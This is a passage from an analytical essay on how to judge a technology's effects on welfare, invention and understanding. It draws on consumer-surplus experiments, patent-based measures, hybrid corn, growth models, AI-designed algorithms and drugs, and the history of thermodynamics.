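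Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, and the invitation appeared at the top of Facebook's news feed. The choices were also less binding than intended. Of the 381 people selected to deactivate, 170 tried and only 113 succeeded, partly because deactivating took at least eight clicks. The researchers say they are confident that the figure is in the trillions of dollars, but not about the exact amount.

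The gains look smaller when measured as growth. Collis reports in a set of slides that counting the benefits of Facebook would add 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth from 2004 to 2017. That is close to what stationary steam engines added to British growth in their best decades, though the steam figures leave out consumer surplus.

### Asking prices, habit and social traps

All of these experiments measure the payment people would accept to give up a service, not what they would pay to get it. The two amounts can differ enormously. People can't pay more than they have, but they can ask for any amount, and they tend to want more for something they already own. Those who are used to a free service may also say they would pay little for it, in protest at being charged.

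Researchers who use asking prices reply that what people would accept to give something up is the right question when they already have it. *How much is social media worth?*, which used auctions to value Facebook, adds a practical reason: participants would have had difficulty bidding for a service they already got free. The right starting point is less obvious when judging a technology's whole effect. One could ask how much people in 2017 would have needed to be paid to give up search engines, or how much people without search engines would have paid to have them. Both questions value the same change, but the second would give a much smaller number. It is sensible to state which question a figure is based on, and not to compare an asking price with GDP as if the two were the same kind of money.

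Habit may also inflate these values, since some of what people ask for to give up a service may compensate them for a few irritable days, not for the loss of something useful. Allcott and his co-authors found that people valued Facebook less after four weeks without it, and concluded that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus.

The 13-country study has some evidence on the other side. Two years after the experiment, the people who had deactivated were 0.2 percentage points more likely to be active on Facebook than everybody else in the survey. This evidence is weak, because 0.2 percent of the 113 people who deactivated is less than one person, and somebody who logs in once a month counts as active. The same researchers make a better reply, which is that GDP already has this fault because it counts spending on things people wish they could stop buying. They also point out that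 the problem is less likely to affect maps and search engines.

The most damaging objection concerns services that people use because everybody else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) ran paid experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other people stayed. They then asked how much the student would need if the other participating students at the same university were leaving too. Finally, they asked whether the student wanted all participants, including themselves, to leave, and what that was worth to them. The students knew that a mass deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of students at their university signed up.

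| What the average user wanted | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment to leave if the others were leaving | $40 | $36 |
| To pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |

The average TikTok user wanted $59 to leave but would have paid $28 for the whole group to leave. If a college without TikTok is worth zero to that user, using TikTok when everyone else does is worth −$28, and being the only one without it is worth $59 less, or −$87. The average user is therefore better off staying while others stay, but would be better off still if nobody had TikTok. Students without an account would have paid even more for everyone else to leave, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. The published version, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), also reports that the value changes from positive to negative when the whole group leaves instead of one user.

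To check whether the students were just expressing a dislike of technology companies, or of watching their friends stare at phones, the researchers ran the same experiment on navigation apps. The value stayed large and positive. The bigger limitation is that the participants were college students and the two platforms are known for social pressure, so the result doesn't show that adults in general would pay to abolish email.

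Standard choice experiments use the wrong counterfactual for measuring the internet's effect on welfare. They compare having the internet with being the one person left out, when the effect is the difference between having it and nobody having it. This can distort the figures even for services that everybody likes. The students in Europe who wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp explained that they used it to arrange things with family, friends and classmates. Being the only ones to lose it would have cut them off, but if it had never existed, their friends would presumably have used another messaging service.

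Correcting for traps would reduce the internet's estimated welfare gain but not eliminate it. In the 13-country study, Google Search ranked above all the social media and messaging apps, and even above meeting friends in person. Whether people look up an address also depends little on whether their friends do. The internet very probably passes the welfare part of the outcome benchmark because of search, maps, email and video, but no available figure for the size of the gain is reliable to within a factor of two.

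### Who gains

An average gain doesn't show who benefits most, but the 13-country study suggests that free services are worth more to poorer people, relative to their incomes, than to richer people. Users in poorer districts valued Facebook about as highly in dollars as users in richer ones. Between countries, 1 percent higher GDP per person went with a 0.68 percent higher value for the ten services. At that rate, people in a country twice as rich would value them only about 1.6 times as highly.

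The comparison between countries is fragile. Most of the 13 are rich, and without Mexico the 0.68 becomes 0.90, close to what it would be if value rose in proportion to income. The comparison also includes only people already on Facebook. According to the IWB Blog, 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. At least 88 percent of people in high-income countries were online, but no more than 23 percent in low-income ones.

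*The Internet and Local Wages* (2012), by Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein, compares American counties between 1995 and 2000, when many people expected the internet to help remote places catch up. Business investment in advanced internet technology was associated with faster wage growth, but mainly in the roughly 6 percent of counties that were already well off and had large, educated populations and many firms that relied on computers. This investment accounted for over half of the gap in wage growth between those counties and the rest. The study covers only five years, early in the commercial internet, and can't rule out that firms invested most where wages were about to rise anyway. Still, people in poor counties could have been getting free email and maps while their wages fell further behind those in places like San Francisco.

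Industrialising England is a useful comparison because historians can follow several parts of welfare there for almost a century. Daniel Gallardo-Albarrán and Herman de Jong combined income, life expectancy, working time and inequality into one measure for 1760 to 1850. Gallardo Albarrán (2022) explains in *Industrialization, health and human welfare* that the parts moved in different directions. Up to 1800, life expectancy rose by five years, which more than made up for a fall in real wages of almost 0.3 percent a year. But people also worked longer, and inequality grew. With those included, welfare fell by about 0.3 percent a year, while GDP per person rose slightly.

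After 1800, wages rose, hours and inequality levelled off, life expectancy stagnated, and welfare grew by about 0.7 percent a year. Compounding this rate with the one before 1800 gives a gain of roughly a quarter over the 90 years, about a fifth less than GDP per person suggests. Over the whole period, health contributed more to the gain than material living standards. Annual working time rose from about 2,500 hours to 3,200, or about 13 more hours a week. Output figures include what people made in those hours but not the loss of rest.

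A measure like this requires a rate of exchange between a year of life and a year's wages, and different rates would produce different results. It also leaves out pollution and education. Because it covers a whole period of industrialisation, the decline before 1800 should not be attributed to the steam engine, since very little steam power was in use then.

The figures in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) suggest that workers did poorly mainly because there was little growth to share, rather than because factory owners took all the gains. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by only 15.9 percent and workers' real earnings by 11.6 percent. Profits grew from 17.2 percent of national income in 1770 to 31.3 percent in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landlords, and labour's share changed little. The population was also growing so fast that, judging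 by earlier experience, real wages should have fallen by about 25 percent by 1820.

### Creating wealth and improving welfare

In *From Wealth to Welfare*, MIT researchers Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon generalize from cases like these. A technology creates wealth when it raises output and profits, and it improves welfare when people live longer, escape poverty or gain rights. Loaiza and Rigobon argue that welfare gains have never followed from a technology's capabilities alone. They also require what the paper calls system-level complements, meaning the institutions, norms, investment, skills and scientific resources that a society builds around the technology. Like the complementary innovations the car needed, these can make a technology useful, but Loaiza and Rigobon also ask whether they make it good for people.

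In their view, as the IWB Blog summarises it, the internet has had too few of them. People needed a computer, a connection and often a bank card to benefit, and those without fell behind. Cheap smartphones later removed much of that barrier, but rules on privacy and data remained underdeveloped. Free universal access, which they see as the nearest digital equivalent to public roads, is still uncommon.

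The distinction is worth keeping. The wage study fits it well, since the counties that gained already had educated workers and firms able to use the technology. But the theory is harder to test, because whenever a technology fails to improve welfare, one can say that some complement was missing. To be useful, the claim has to specify the complement in advance, so that researchers can compare places that had it with places that didn't. The market supplied the cheap smartphones, so a missing complement isn't always a reason for public investment.

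### Generative AI

Estimates of the consumer surplus from generative AI have risen quickly. Collis and Brynjolfsson put it at $97 billion for the United States in 2024, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Later surveys gave $116 billion in July 2025 and $172 billion in March 2026. The latest figure from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab is $183 billion, for July 2026. Between March and July 2026, the number of users grew, but average value per user fell slightly.

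Companies' worldwide consumer revenue from these tools was about $14.2 billion in 2025, so users appear to gain far more than the companies do. That conclusion depends on using the average benefit per user, because the total based on the median user is only about $16 billion. But the median has grown faster than the average, from $3.39 a month in July 2025 to $11.48 in March 2026, which suggests that the benefit is no longer confined to a few enthusiasts.

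These surveys share the weaknesses of the earlier ones and have a few of their own. The question was hypothetical, and people who answer online surveys are probably keener users of AI than most. Almost half of the respondents used the tools for work, so some of the surplus may overlap with pay and output that GDP already includes. Respondents also had to imagine giving up AI while everyone else kept it. A student who uses a chatbot mainly because her classmates do would want a lot of money to stop, even if she would prefer that none of them had it. The totals also leave out harm, including any loss of skill. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many people find generative AI useful, but not yet of its net effect on welfare.

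AI could improve welfare more in health than in any other area, but health is also where people can most easily mistake a capability for a benefit. Microsoft tested an AI system called MAI-DxO on simulated cases, in which it asked questions and ordered tests, and reported that it reached the right diagnosis more often than physicians did.

That is an impressive result, but the cases were simulated, so no patient's health changed. Suppose that in every 100 real cases such a system made 40 more correct diagnoses than physicians, that the correct diagnosis changed the treatment in half of those 40, and that the new treatment helped half of those patients. Ten people in 100 would then benefit, minus anyone harmed by unnecessary tests. The true figures could be much higher or lower. Real patients also forget symptoms and skip appointments, and their doctors may ignore the system or might have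 reached the same diagnosis a week later without it. To measure the actual benefit, researchers would have to give the system to some clinics at random and not to others, then count deaths, complications and days of illness in both groups.

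## Judging whether a technology has produced more invention

People who say a technology has produced more invention can mean that it is itself a major invention, that it prompts inventions in the sectors that use it, or that it makes inventing faster. The steam engine was a major invention and prompted others, but owning one didn't help an engineer think up and test new machines much faster.

### Major inventions

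Joel Mokyr classifies inventions by how new they are. Microinventions are "small, incremental steps that improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques", and macroinventions are radical new ideas "without a clear precedent". Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero point out in *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution* (2021) that each kind depends on the other. For example, Edmund Cartwright's power loom worked, but its defects greatly limited its use until Thomas Johnson and later Richard Roberts improved it.

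The boundary is hard to draw even for famous cases. Nearly everyone counts James Watt's separate condenser as a macroinvention, yet his patent describes a way of saving steam and fuel in "fire engines", which mine owners had been using for decades. The first cars were largely carriages with engines, so the internal combustion engine may be a better example of a macroinvention than the car. For the internet, the best candidate is probably packet switching, which cuts a message into blocks that travel separately and are put back together by the receiving computer.

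A cluster of macroinventions may also fail to lead to further invention. Mokyr finds it easy to imagine a Europe that adopted the spinning machines, cheap wrought iron and stationary steam engines of 1750–1800 and then kept using them without developing much more. Its wealth would have risen once and then levelled off.

### Inventions in the sectors that use it

By definition, a general-purpose technology prompts further inventions. A standard example is the Corliss steam engine, which George Corliss patented in the United States in 1849. In *A General-Purpose Technology at Work*, Rosenberg and Trajtenberg (2004) used detailed records of where Americans installed Corliss engines and waterwheels. They found that the Corliss engine, which freed factories from riverside sites, spurred industry's move into large cities, which then grew further.

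This is good evidence that a better engine led its users to reorganise, but moving a factory isn't an invention. Cities may well have made manufacturers more inventive by bringing mechanics, suppliers and customers together. To show that the engine led to more invention in this way, someone would have to compare inventions in places that got Corliss engines early with inventions in similar places that kept their waterwheels.

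Individual chains of invention are easier to trace. *Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018) gives the example of cheap microchips, which made video games possible. The games industry then spurred the development of graphics chips, which AI researchers now use to train neural networks. The automobile led to smaller inventions, such as the kits that 22 companies sold for turning cars into tractors.

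Anyone can compile a list like this for almost any technology, so the test for each item is whether it would have been invented without the technology. The tractor kits plainly depended on the car, but Crafts pointed out that the major textile machines didn't depend on steam.

### Inventing a method of inventing

The economist Zvi Griliches studied how American farmers took up hybrid corn, which he called "an invention of a method of inventing" in his dissertation, *Hybrid Corn* (1957). Breeders self-pollinate corn for at least four years, keeping the best plants of each generation. The resulting inbred lines are feeble, but crossing two unrelated ones restores their vigour, and some of the offspring are much better than ordinary corn. Breeders had to repeat this work for each region, because a variety that suits Iowa may not suit Alabama's growing season, insects and diseases.

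The method took a long time to reach farmers:

- **1908:** George Shull suggests crossing inbred lines, but the feeble parent plants yield so little seed that it would be very expensive.
- **1918:** Donald Jones solves the problem with the double cross, which crosses two plants that are already hybrids.
- **1925:** Henry A. Wallace, who founds a seed company the next year, writes that nobody has such seed for sale and predicts a revolution within 10 or 15 years.
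- **Early 1930s:** Superior hybrids become available in the Corn Belt.
- **1935–40:** Hybrids go from 6 to 90 percent of Iowa's corn acreage.
- **Mid-1940s:** Good hybrids begin to appear in the South.

Griliches (1960) reports in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that hybrid corn yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than the old varieties. He warns against blaming southern farmers for their late start, since for years they had no suitable hybrids to plant. Southern experiment stations had produced few important hybrids, while those in Minnesota and Wisconsin had started early and contributed more than the size of their corn crops would suggest. A method of inventing therefore produces little where nobody pays people to apply it.

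Evenson and Kislev (2005), in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*, see the same pattern in the modern crop varieties bred for poorer countries. Plant breeding only produces better plants, but Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, suggested that deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, could become a general-purpose method of invention. They thought this might matter more than any gain in the efficiency of the existing economy.

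### How much faster can research get?

Whether AI produces more invention depends largely on the parts of research it can't do. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation. They begin with a simple model by Joseph Zeira, in which the long-run growth rate of output per worker is g ÷ (1 − α), where g is the growth rate of productivity and α is the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance. If g is 1 percent, automating half of all tasks instead of a third raises growth from 1.5 to 2 percent a year. Growth should therefore have kept rising as automation spread, but it was roughly constant for most of the twentieth century.

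Aghion and his co-authors explain this in the same way as the example of essays and buildings: some tasks are essential and hard to improve. They apply the idea to research with an ideas production function, which can be written as:

ΔA = A^φ × R

R = (average of X^ρ across all research tasks)^(1/ρ)

A is the stock of ideas, ΔA is the number of new ideas in a year, and R is effective research effort. X is the amount of work that people or machines put into a task. The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. The exponent ρ describes how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another, and a negative ρ means it does so poorly. For example, a laboratory with a hundred times as many hypotheses but the same number of experiments doesn't make a hundred times as many discoveries.

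Suppose ρ is −1, which makes R equal to 1 divided by the average of 1/X. At first people do everything, X is 1 for every task, and R is 1. Machines then take over half the tasks and do ten times as much of each. The people who used to do those tasks move to the other half, where X doubles to 2. The average of 1/X is now ½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1/2, or 0.3, so research goes about 3.3 times as fast.

| Share of tasks that machines do | Machines do 10 times as much | Machines do 1,000 times as much | Upper limit |
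|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 3.3 times as fast | 3.99 times as fast | 4 times as fast |
| Nine-tenths | 10 times as fast | 92 times as fast | 100 times as fast |

Making the machines a hundred times more productive hardly helps when people still do half the tasks, whereas automating more of the tasks helps a lot. These numbers also assume that people can switch jobs. If mathematicians can't run clinical trials, X stays at 1 for the tasks that people do, and the limit with half the tasks automated falls from 4 to 2. People who expect explosive growth generally believe that machines will soon do nearly all of the tasks, including the physical ones, but the limit in the model disappears only if machines do all of them.

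### Ideas are getting harder to find

Any gain from AI also has to be seen against a decline in research productivity. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate that research produces divided by the effective number of researchers. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Research productivity across the American economy has fallen by about 5 percent a year since the 1930s, which halves it roughly every 14 years. Growth has continued because the number of researchers has risen so much.

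In the ideas production function, this means φ is below 1. The growth rate of ideas is A^(φ−1) × R, so it falls as A rises unless R keeps rising. If the decline is 5 percent a year, a one-off fourfold speed-up in research would offset about 27 years of it. So, as with older technologies, steady growth in the 2030s would not show that AI had done nothing. Growth in the number of discoveries would not show that AI had helped, either, if the number of researchers had grown just as fast.

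Part of the decline comes from measuring ideas by percentage growth. If a team of breeders adds two bushels an acre every year, that is a gain of 5 percent when the yield is 40 bushels but 1.25 percent when it is 160. By this measure their productivity has fallen by three-quarters, although they add as much corn as ever. Percentage growth is a reasonable measure in a study of economic growth, but a fall in it doesn't mean the breeders have become less inventive.

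### Counting patents

Patent records go back centuries, so they are the obvious place to look for inventions. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) finds that the number of American patents per person was roughly flat from 1870 to 1930, lower until 1980, and then much higher. If these counts tracked invention accurately, the car and the aeroplane would have made no difference to the rate of invention, and nylon and the microchip would have arrived during a slump.

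Patent counts give every patent the same weight. In 2002 a five-year-old, Steven Olson, received a patent for a method of swinging on a swing. Counts also leave out unpatented inventions, which in Britain included the spinning mule and the air balloon.

Nuvolari and his co-authors account for differences in patents' importance by scoring the quality of all 13,070 patents granted in England between 1700 and 1850. Their index combines three counts: how often a patent appears in a nineteenth-century guide to the technical and legal literature, how many of ten modern reference books mention it, and how many of nine biographical sources mention the inventor. After they adjust for period and industry, Watt's separate condenser ranks first.

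Combining several sources corrects some odd results. The nineteenth-century guide has one reference to John Kay's flying shuttle, which transformed weaving, and nine to a steamboat by Jonathan Hulls that he apparently never tried out. The modern books rank Kay above Hulls, but they also make the index partly a measure of fame. Watt scores well because historians have written so much about him, so his first place isn't independent evidence that he deserved their attention.

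### Reading the patents

Kelly and his co-authors wanted a measure that doesn't depend on anybody's later opinion, so they used the text of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. Their method has four steps:

1. Give each term in a patent a weight, which is high if the patent uses the term often and earlier patents rarely did.
2. Score the similarity of each pair of patents from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions).
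3. Add up a patent's similarity to those from the five years before it, and separately to those from the ten years after it.
4. Divide the later total by the earlier one.

A patent that resembles little before it and much after it gets a high score. If its similarity totals are 20 for earlier patents and 60 for later ones, the score is 3. A routine patent in a busy field might have totals of 60 and 60, for a score of 1. The first step weights each phrase by how rare it was in earlier patents only. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for a motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", and tens of thousands of others later used it. A standard text comparison would give the phrase little weight because it became common, which would penalise Tesla's patent for its influence.

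They call a patent a breakthrough if its score, adjusted for year of issue, is in the top 10 percent. Breakthroughs came in three waves, from 1870 to 1880, from 1920 to 1935, and from 1985 onwards. As a check, they compiled a list of about 250 historically important patents, whose average score was higher than that of 74 percent of all patents. The measure is still badly wrong in some cases, placing pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

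The measure is also of limited use for the three worked cases. Its records begin more than seventy years after Watt's patent. The transport breakthroughs that Kelly and his co-authors single out are in railways, airships and aeroplanes, not cars. Computer networks appear among the breakthroughs of the 1980s and 1990s, but the measure can't count the basic rules by which computers exchange data over the internet, because their designers published them for anyone to use. It may also overstate the most recent wave, because companies began to patent software much more often, and a patent scores well if many similar ones follow it.

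### Citations and use

Citations can show whether an idea has spread beyond its own field. Klinger and his co-authors studied about 134,000 preprints in computer science and machine learning and found that, by 2018, deep learning had grown quickly, spread into new fields and had an impact there. This is useful evidence of its reach, but it doesn't show that using deep learning in those fields led to anything that worked.

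Patent citations are unreliable for judging old inventions, because the American patent office has recorded them consistently only since 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent received its first recorded citation in 1956. Recent citations can also be strange. For example, patents on DNA-binding proteins cite Olson's patent on a method of swinging on a swing, and patent examiners added many of the citations to it.

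The remaining option is to count the products that reach users, as Griliches did with acres of hybrid corn. Such counts exist for all three worked cases, but they depend on prices, wages and roads as well as invention.

| Measure | Steam engine | Automobile | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| American patents per person | Too late for Watt | Flat as the car arrived | Sharp rise after 1980 |
| English patent quality, 1700–1850 | Watt's condenser ranks first | Too early | Too early |
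| Breakthroughs by text, 1840–2010 | Too late for Watt | No clear wave of its own | Network patents rank high |
| Patent citations | Almost none recorded | Few before 1947 | Usable |
| Products in use | About 2,500 British engines built by 1800 | 8 cars per 100 Americans in 1920 | 22.5 hours a week per American in 2018 |

None of these measures can rank the three technologies against one another. The last row covers all three, but it measures diffusion rather than invention, and the units differ.

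### How far AI's inventions have got

These measures are even less useful for AI. The text-based score needs ten years of later patents, so a patent from 2026 can't have a full score until 2036. For now, the best approach is to check how far particular inventions have gone from idea to successful test to use.

Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest way to staff an airline's flights. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-made algorithm for it that is strongly polynomial, meaning that it is efficient and that its number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimisation, describes finding such an algorithm as one of the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). It is unusually clear what would have happened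 without AI, because mathematicians had tried for decades without success.

Whether people will use the new algorithm is a separate question. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method could solve linear programs efficiently in theory, but it was too slow in practice to replace existing methods. Interior-point methods, which followed in 1984, were adopted in commercial software. The new algorithm might turn out like either of these. To find out, engineers would have to test it against existing software on real problems.

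**Proteins.** *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which OpenAI published on the same day, reports laboratory tests of proteins that its general-purpose models designed to attach to particular target molecules. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026) that about one in nine designs bound to its target. These are tested inventions, but at an early stage, because a protein that binds in a laboratory may still be toxic, break down in the body or have no effect on the disease it is meant to treat.

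Specialised biology models could already design proteins, and some helped supply sequences and choose candidates in this work. The advance is therefore smaller than a comparison with unaided biologists would suggest, though it is still striking that a general-purpose model can design proteins at all.

Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target for the drug rentosertib and to design its molecule. The drug is meant to treat a disease that scars the lungs. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, the amount of air that patients on the highest dose could breathe out had risen by an average of 98 millilitres, while in the placebo group it had fallen by an average of 20. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 people, so a larger and longer trial would have to confirm the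 benefit.

In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. About 40 percent passed the second phase, which looks for signs that a drug works, and that rate is ordinary. The samples were small, but the results suggest that AI became good at designing safe molecules before it became good at predicting which ones would help patients. Trials are also the kind of task that limits R in the ideas production function, because designing a drug faster does not shorten the time needed to follow patients.

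Research output as a whole has certainly grown. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many as those who didn't. It also found that AI-assisted research covered a nearly 5 percent narrower range of topics. The threefold difference can't all be attributed to AI, since productive scientists with large teams may also be the quickest to try new tools.

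Counts of papers are becoming less useful. In September 2026 the preprint server arXiv received 40,363 submissions, roughly twice as many as two years earlier. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), its staff reported more "thin papers of narrow scope" and limited each submitter to two papers a month. If AI makes papers easier to write, the number of papers can double without any increase in discoveries.

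Evidence on patents is weaker still. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that an AI tool had raised patent filings at a materials laboratory by 39 percent. Economists and newspapers cited it widely. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, so the figure is not reliable evidence.

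### Does an invention count before anyone uses it?

One view is that an invention counts only once people adopt it. Nuvolari and his co-authors' list of top patents gives this view some support, because it includes John Barber's gas turbine of 1791 and Robert Stirling's hot-air engine, neither of which had much economic effect in the period. Engineers of the time couldn't build a useful gas turbine, and the first jet aircraft, which was powered by one, didn't fly until 1939, so Barber's patent wasn't transformative for well over a century.

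The opposing view is that a new method of inventing is transformative before its products spread, because it changes what people can invent next. Hybrid corn supports this view. Farmers couldn't buy the seed in 1925, although the step that made the later hybrids practical had come seven years earlier. Someone who counted only the acres planted with hybrids would have missed its importance until the mid-1930s. Wallace predicted hybrid corn's success, but people remember his forecast because it was right.

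Griliches's data suggest a sensible position between the two. He ranked areas by the year hybrids first clearly beat the old varieties in field trials, and again by the year farmers planted hybrids on 10 percent of their corn land. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. Among areas where hybrids caught on, the timing of successful trials was therefore an excellent guide to which would adopt them first. It seems fair to say that a method has increased invention once it has repeatedly produced things that pass a demanding test and that people would not have produced as soon without it.

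A test is more informative the closer it comes to measuring what users want. The corn trials measured yield, which farmers wanted to increase. A binding test is much further from what a patient wants, so the 11 percent is weak evidence about future medicines. A proof is enough to establish the mathematical claim about the linear programming algorithm, but it is little evidence of whether an airline will save money.

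By this standard, AI has already increased invention in algorithm design and is promising but unproven in medicine. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, also thinks AI is probably a new method of invention, and expects its full economic effects to take time because firms and institutions have to reorganise around it. AI-designed drugs will need laboratories, hospitals and patients willing to join trials, just as hybrid corn needed experiment stations and seed companies in every region.

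## Judging whether a technology has deepened understanding

Understanding is the remaining part of the outcome benchmark, and it needs its own evidence because neither inventions nor correct answers guarantee it. Hybrid corn, for example, was an excellent invention that fed people, but American farmers planted it for decades while geneticists disagreed about why crossing two weak lines produces a vigorous plant.

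### True answers and understanding

The first few odd numbers add up to squares: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A computer could confirm this for the first million cases, and someone who trusted it would know that the pattern held in those cases without knowing why. The reason is easy to see with tiles. Turning a 3-by-3 square into a 4-by-4 one takes seven tiles, laid along two adjacent sides and the corner between them. The next border takes nine. Anyone who sees this can also work out that the first n even numbers add up to n² + n, because each even number is one more than the odd number in the same position.

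In *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, the philosopher Henk de Regt treats understanding as this kind of ability. He holds that scientists understand something when they explain it with an intelligible theory, and that a theory is intelligible if they have the skills to use it fruitfully. One sign of this skill is that they can tell roughly what will happen without calculating. Someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed tin will raise the pressure inside, since the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. De Regt's claim that people can also understand things by means of a theory that isn't true is harder to accept.

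In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston similarly judged mathematicians' success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". One of his examples was the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that worked through well over a thousand cases. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the proof, because mathematicians already believed that four colours were enough and wanted to know why.

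As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, people who quote William Thurston's essay often forget that he was defending his own work. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited his geometrization programme, whose proof he never fully published, as an example of speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they replied that Thurston was describing the understanding a teacher might want to instil, and that he had avoided discussing the need for a reliable written record. Their objection is a good reason to check whether a result is correct before asking whether anyone understands it, but the question of understanding still has to be asked.

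Four checks follow from these accounts:

1. Can a person explain why the result holds, without just citing a machine's verdict?
2. Can they predict what will happen in a case nobody has worked out yet?
3. Can they teach it to others, who then pass the first two checks?
4. Can people use the idea on a different problem?

Each answer should include a name and a date, because "we now understand heat" is too vague to test. A fluent speaker can bluff through the first check, but the second is much harder to fake. The fourth check concerns the idea rather than the formula, because an engineer can copy a formula from a handbook without understanding it.

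### Steam and the theory of heat

Thomas Newcomen had a steam engine pumping water from a mine in 1712. More than a century later, engineers still couldn't say what limited the amount of work they could get from a ton of coal. They partly understood why engines worked, because experimenters in the 1640s and 1650s had shown that the atmosphere has weight, and in Newcomen's engine the atmosphere pushed the piston down when the steam beneath it condensed. But builders improved their engines mostly by trial and measurement.

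In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824), the French military engineer Sadi Carnot asked whether there is a limit to the work an engine can get from heat. He argued that an engine does work only when heat passes from something hot to something cold, much as a waterwheel needs a fall of water. A perfect engine, without friction or leaks, could also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold side to the hot side. If somebody built a better engine, which got more work from the same heat between the same two temperatures, it could drive the perfect engine backwards and return all the heat to the hot side, with work left over. The pair would produce work from nothing for ever. Carnot took this to be impossible, so no engine can do better than the perfect one. The most work anyone can get from a quantity of heat therefore depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine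 runs on steam, air or alcohol.

Carnot based this argument on a false theory. He treated heat as a fluid that nobody could create or destroy, whereas an engine turns some of its heat into work. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson rebuilt the argument without the fluid around 1850, and its main conclusion survived. This supports de Regt's claim up to a point, since Carnot understood why the temperatures mattered but was wrong about where the work came from.

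The later theory put a number on the limit:

largest share of heat that can become work = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

Both temperatures are in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. Water boils at 100°C (373 kelvins) at ordinary atmospheric pressure and at about 180°C (453 kelvins) at ten times that pressure. If the condenser is at 40°C (313 kelvins), raising the pressure this much lifts the limit from 16 percent to 31 percent. Real engines were much less efficient than either limit, but the higher limit explains why raising the pressure could save fuel. Cornish engineers had been saving fuel since the 1810s by letting high-pressure steam expand in the cylinder, without a general theory of why it worked.

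Thermodynamics, as the new science came to be called, passes all four checks. Engineers could predict that changing the liquid in the boiler wouldn't raise the limit on an engine's efficiency. William Rankine taught the theory at Glasgow and published a textbook for engineers in 1859. Carnot's engine run in reverse is a refrigerator, and chemists later used the same principles to work out which reactions can happen on their own.

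In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), Joel Mokyr distinguishes knowledge of how to do things from knowledge of how nature behaves, which includes knowing why a technique works. He argues that people can use a technique with very little of the second kind, but then they find it hard to improve because they can't tell which experiments are hopeless. With steam, practice and theory influenced each other. Carnot developed his principle by studying engines that practical men had built, and in the 1890s Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's ideal cycle when he designed a new engine.

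The steam engine deserves credit for only part of the theory of heat. Robert Mayer, a ship's doctor, came to the conservation of energy after noticing the colour of sailors' blood in the tropics, and James Joule began with electric motors. The engine deserves more credit for Carnot's principle, because without engines it is hard to see who would have asked how much work a fire could do.

### The telescope and the automobile

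In 1610 Galileo used a telescope to discover four moons of Jupiter, and later that year he found that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon. The old Earth-centred system ruled this out, because in that system Venus never passes behind the Sun and so should never look almost fully lit from Earth. Very few people owned a telescope, and it hardly changed how anyone outside astronomy spent the day. The telescope also didn't explain by itself why the planets moved as they did, which Isaac Newton did in 1687.

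The automobile had nearly the opposite record. It rearranged American homes, schools and shops, but physicists learned little from it that was fundamental. The best counterexample is probably the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit's work on smog. In the early 1950s he found that sunlight acting on exhaust fumes produces ozone. His discovery shaped the study of air pollution, but it was modest compared with thermodynamics.

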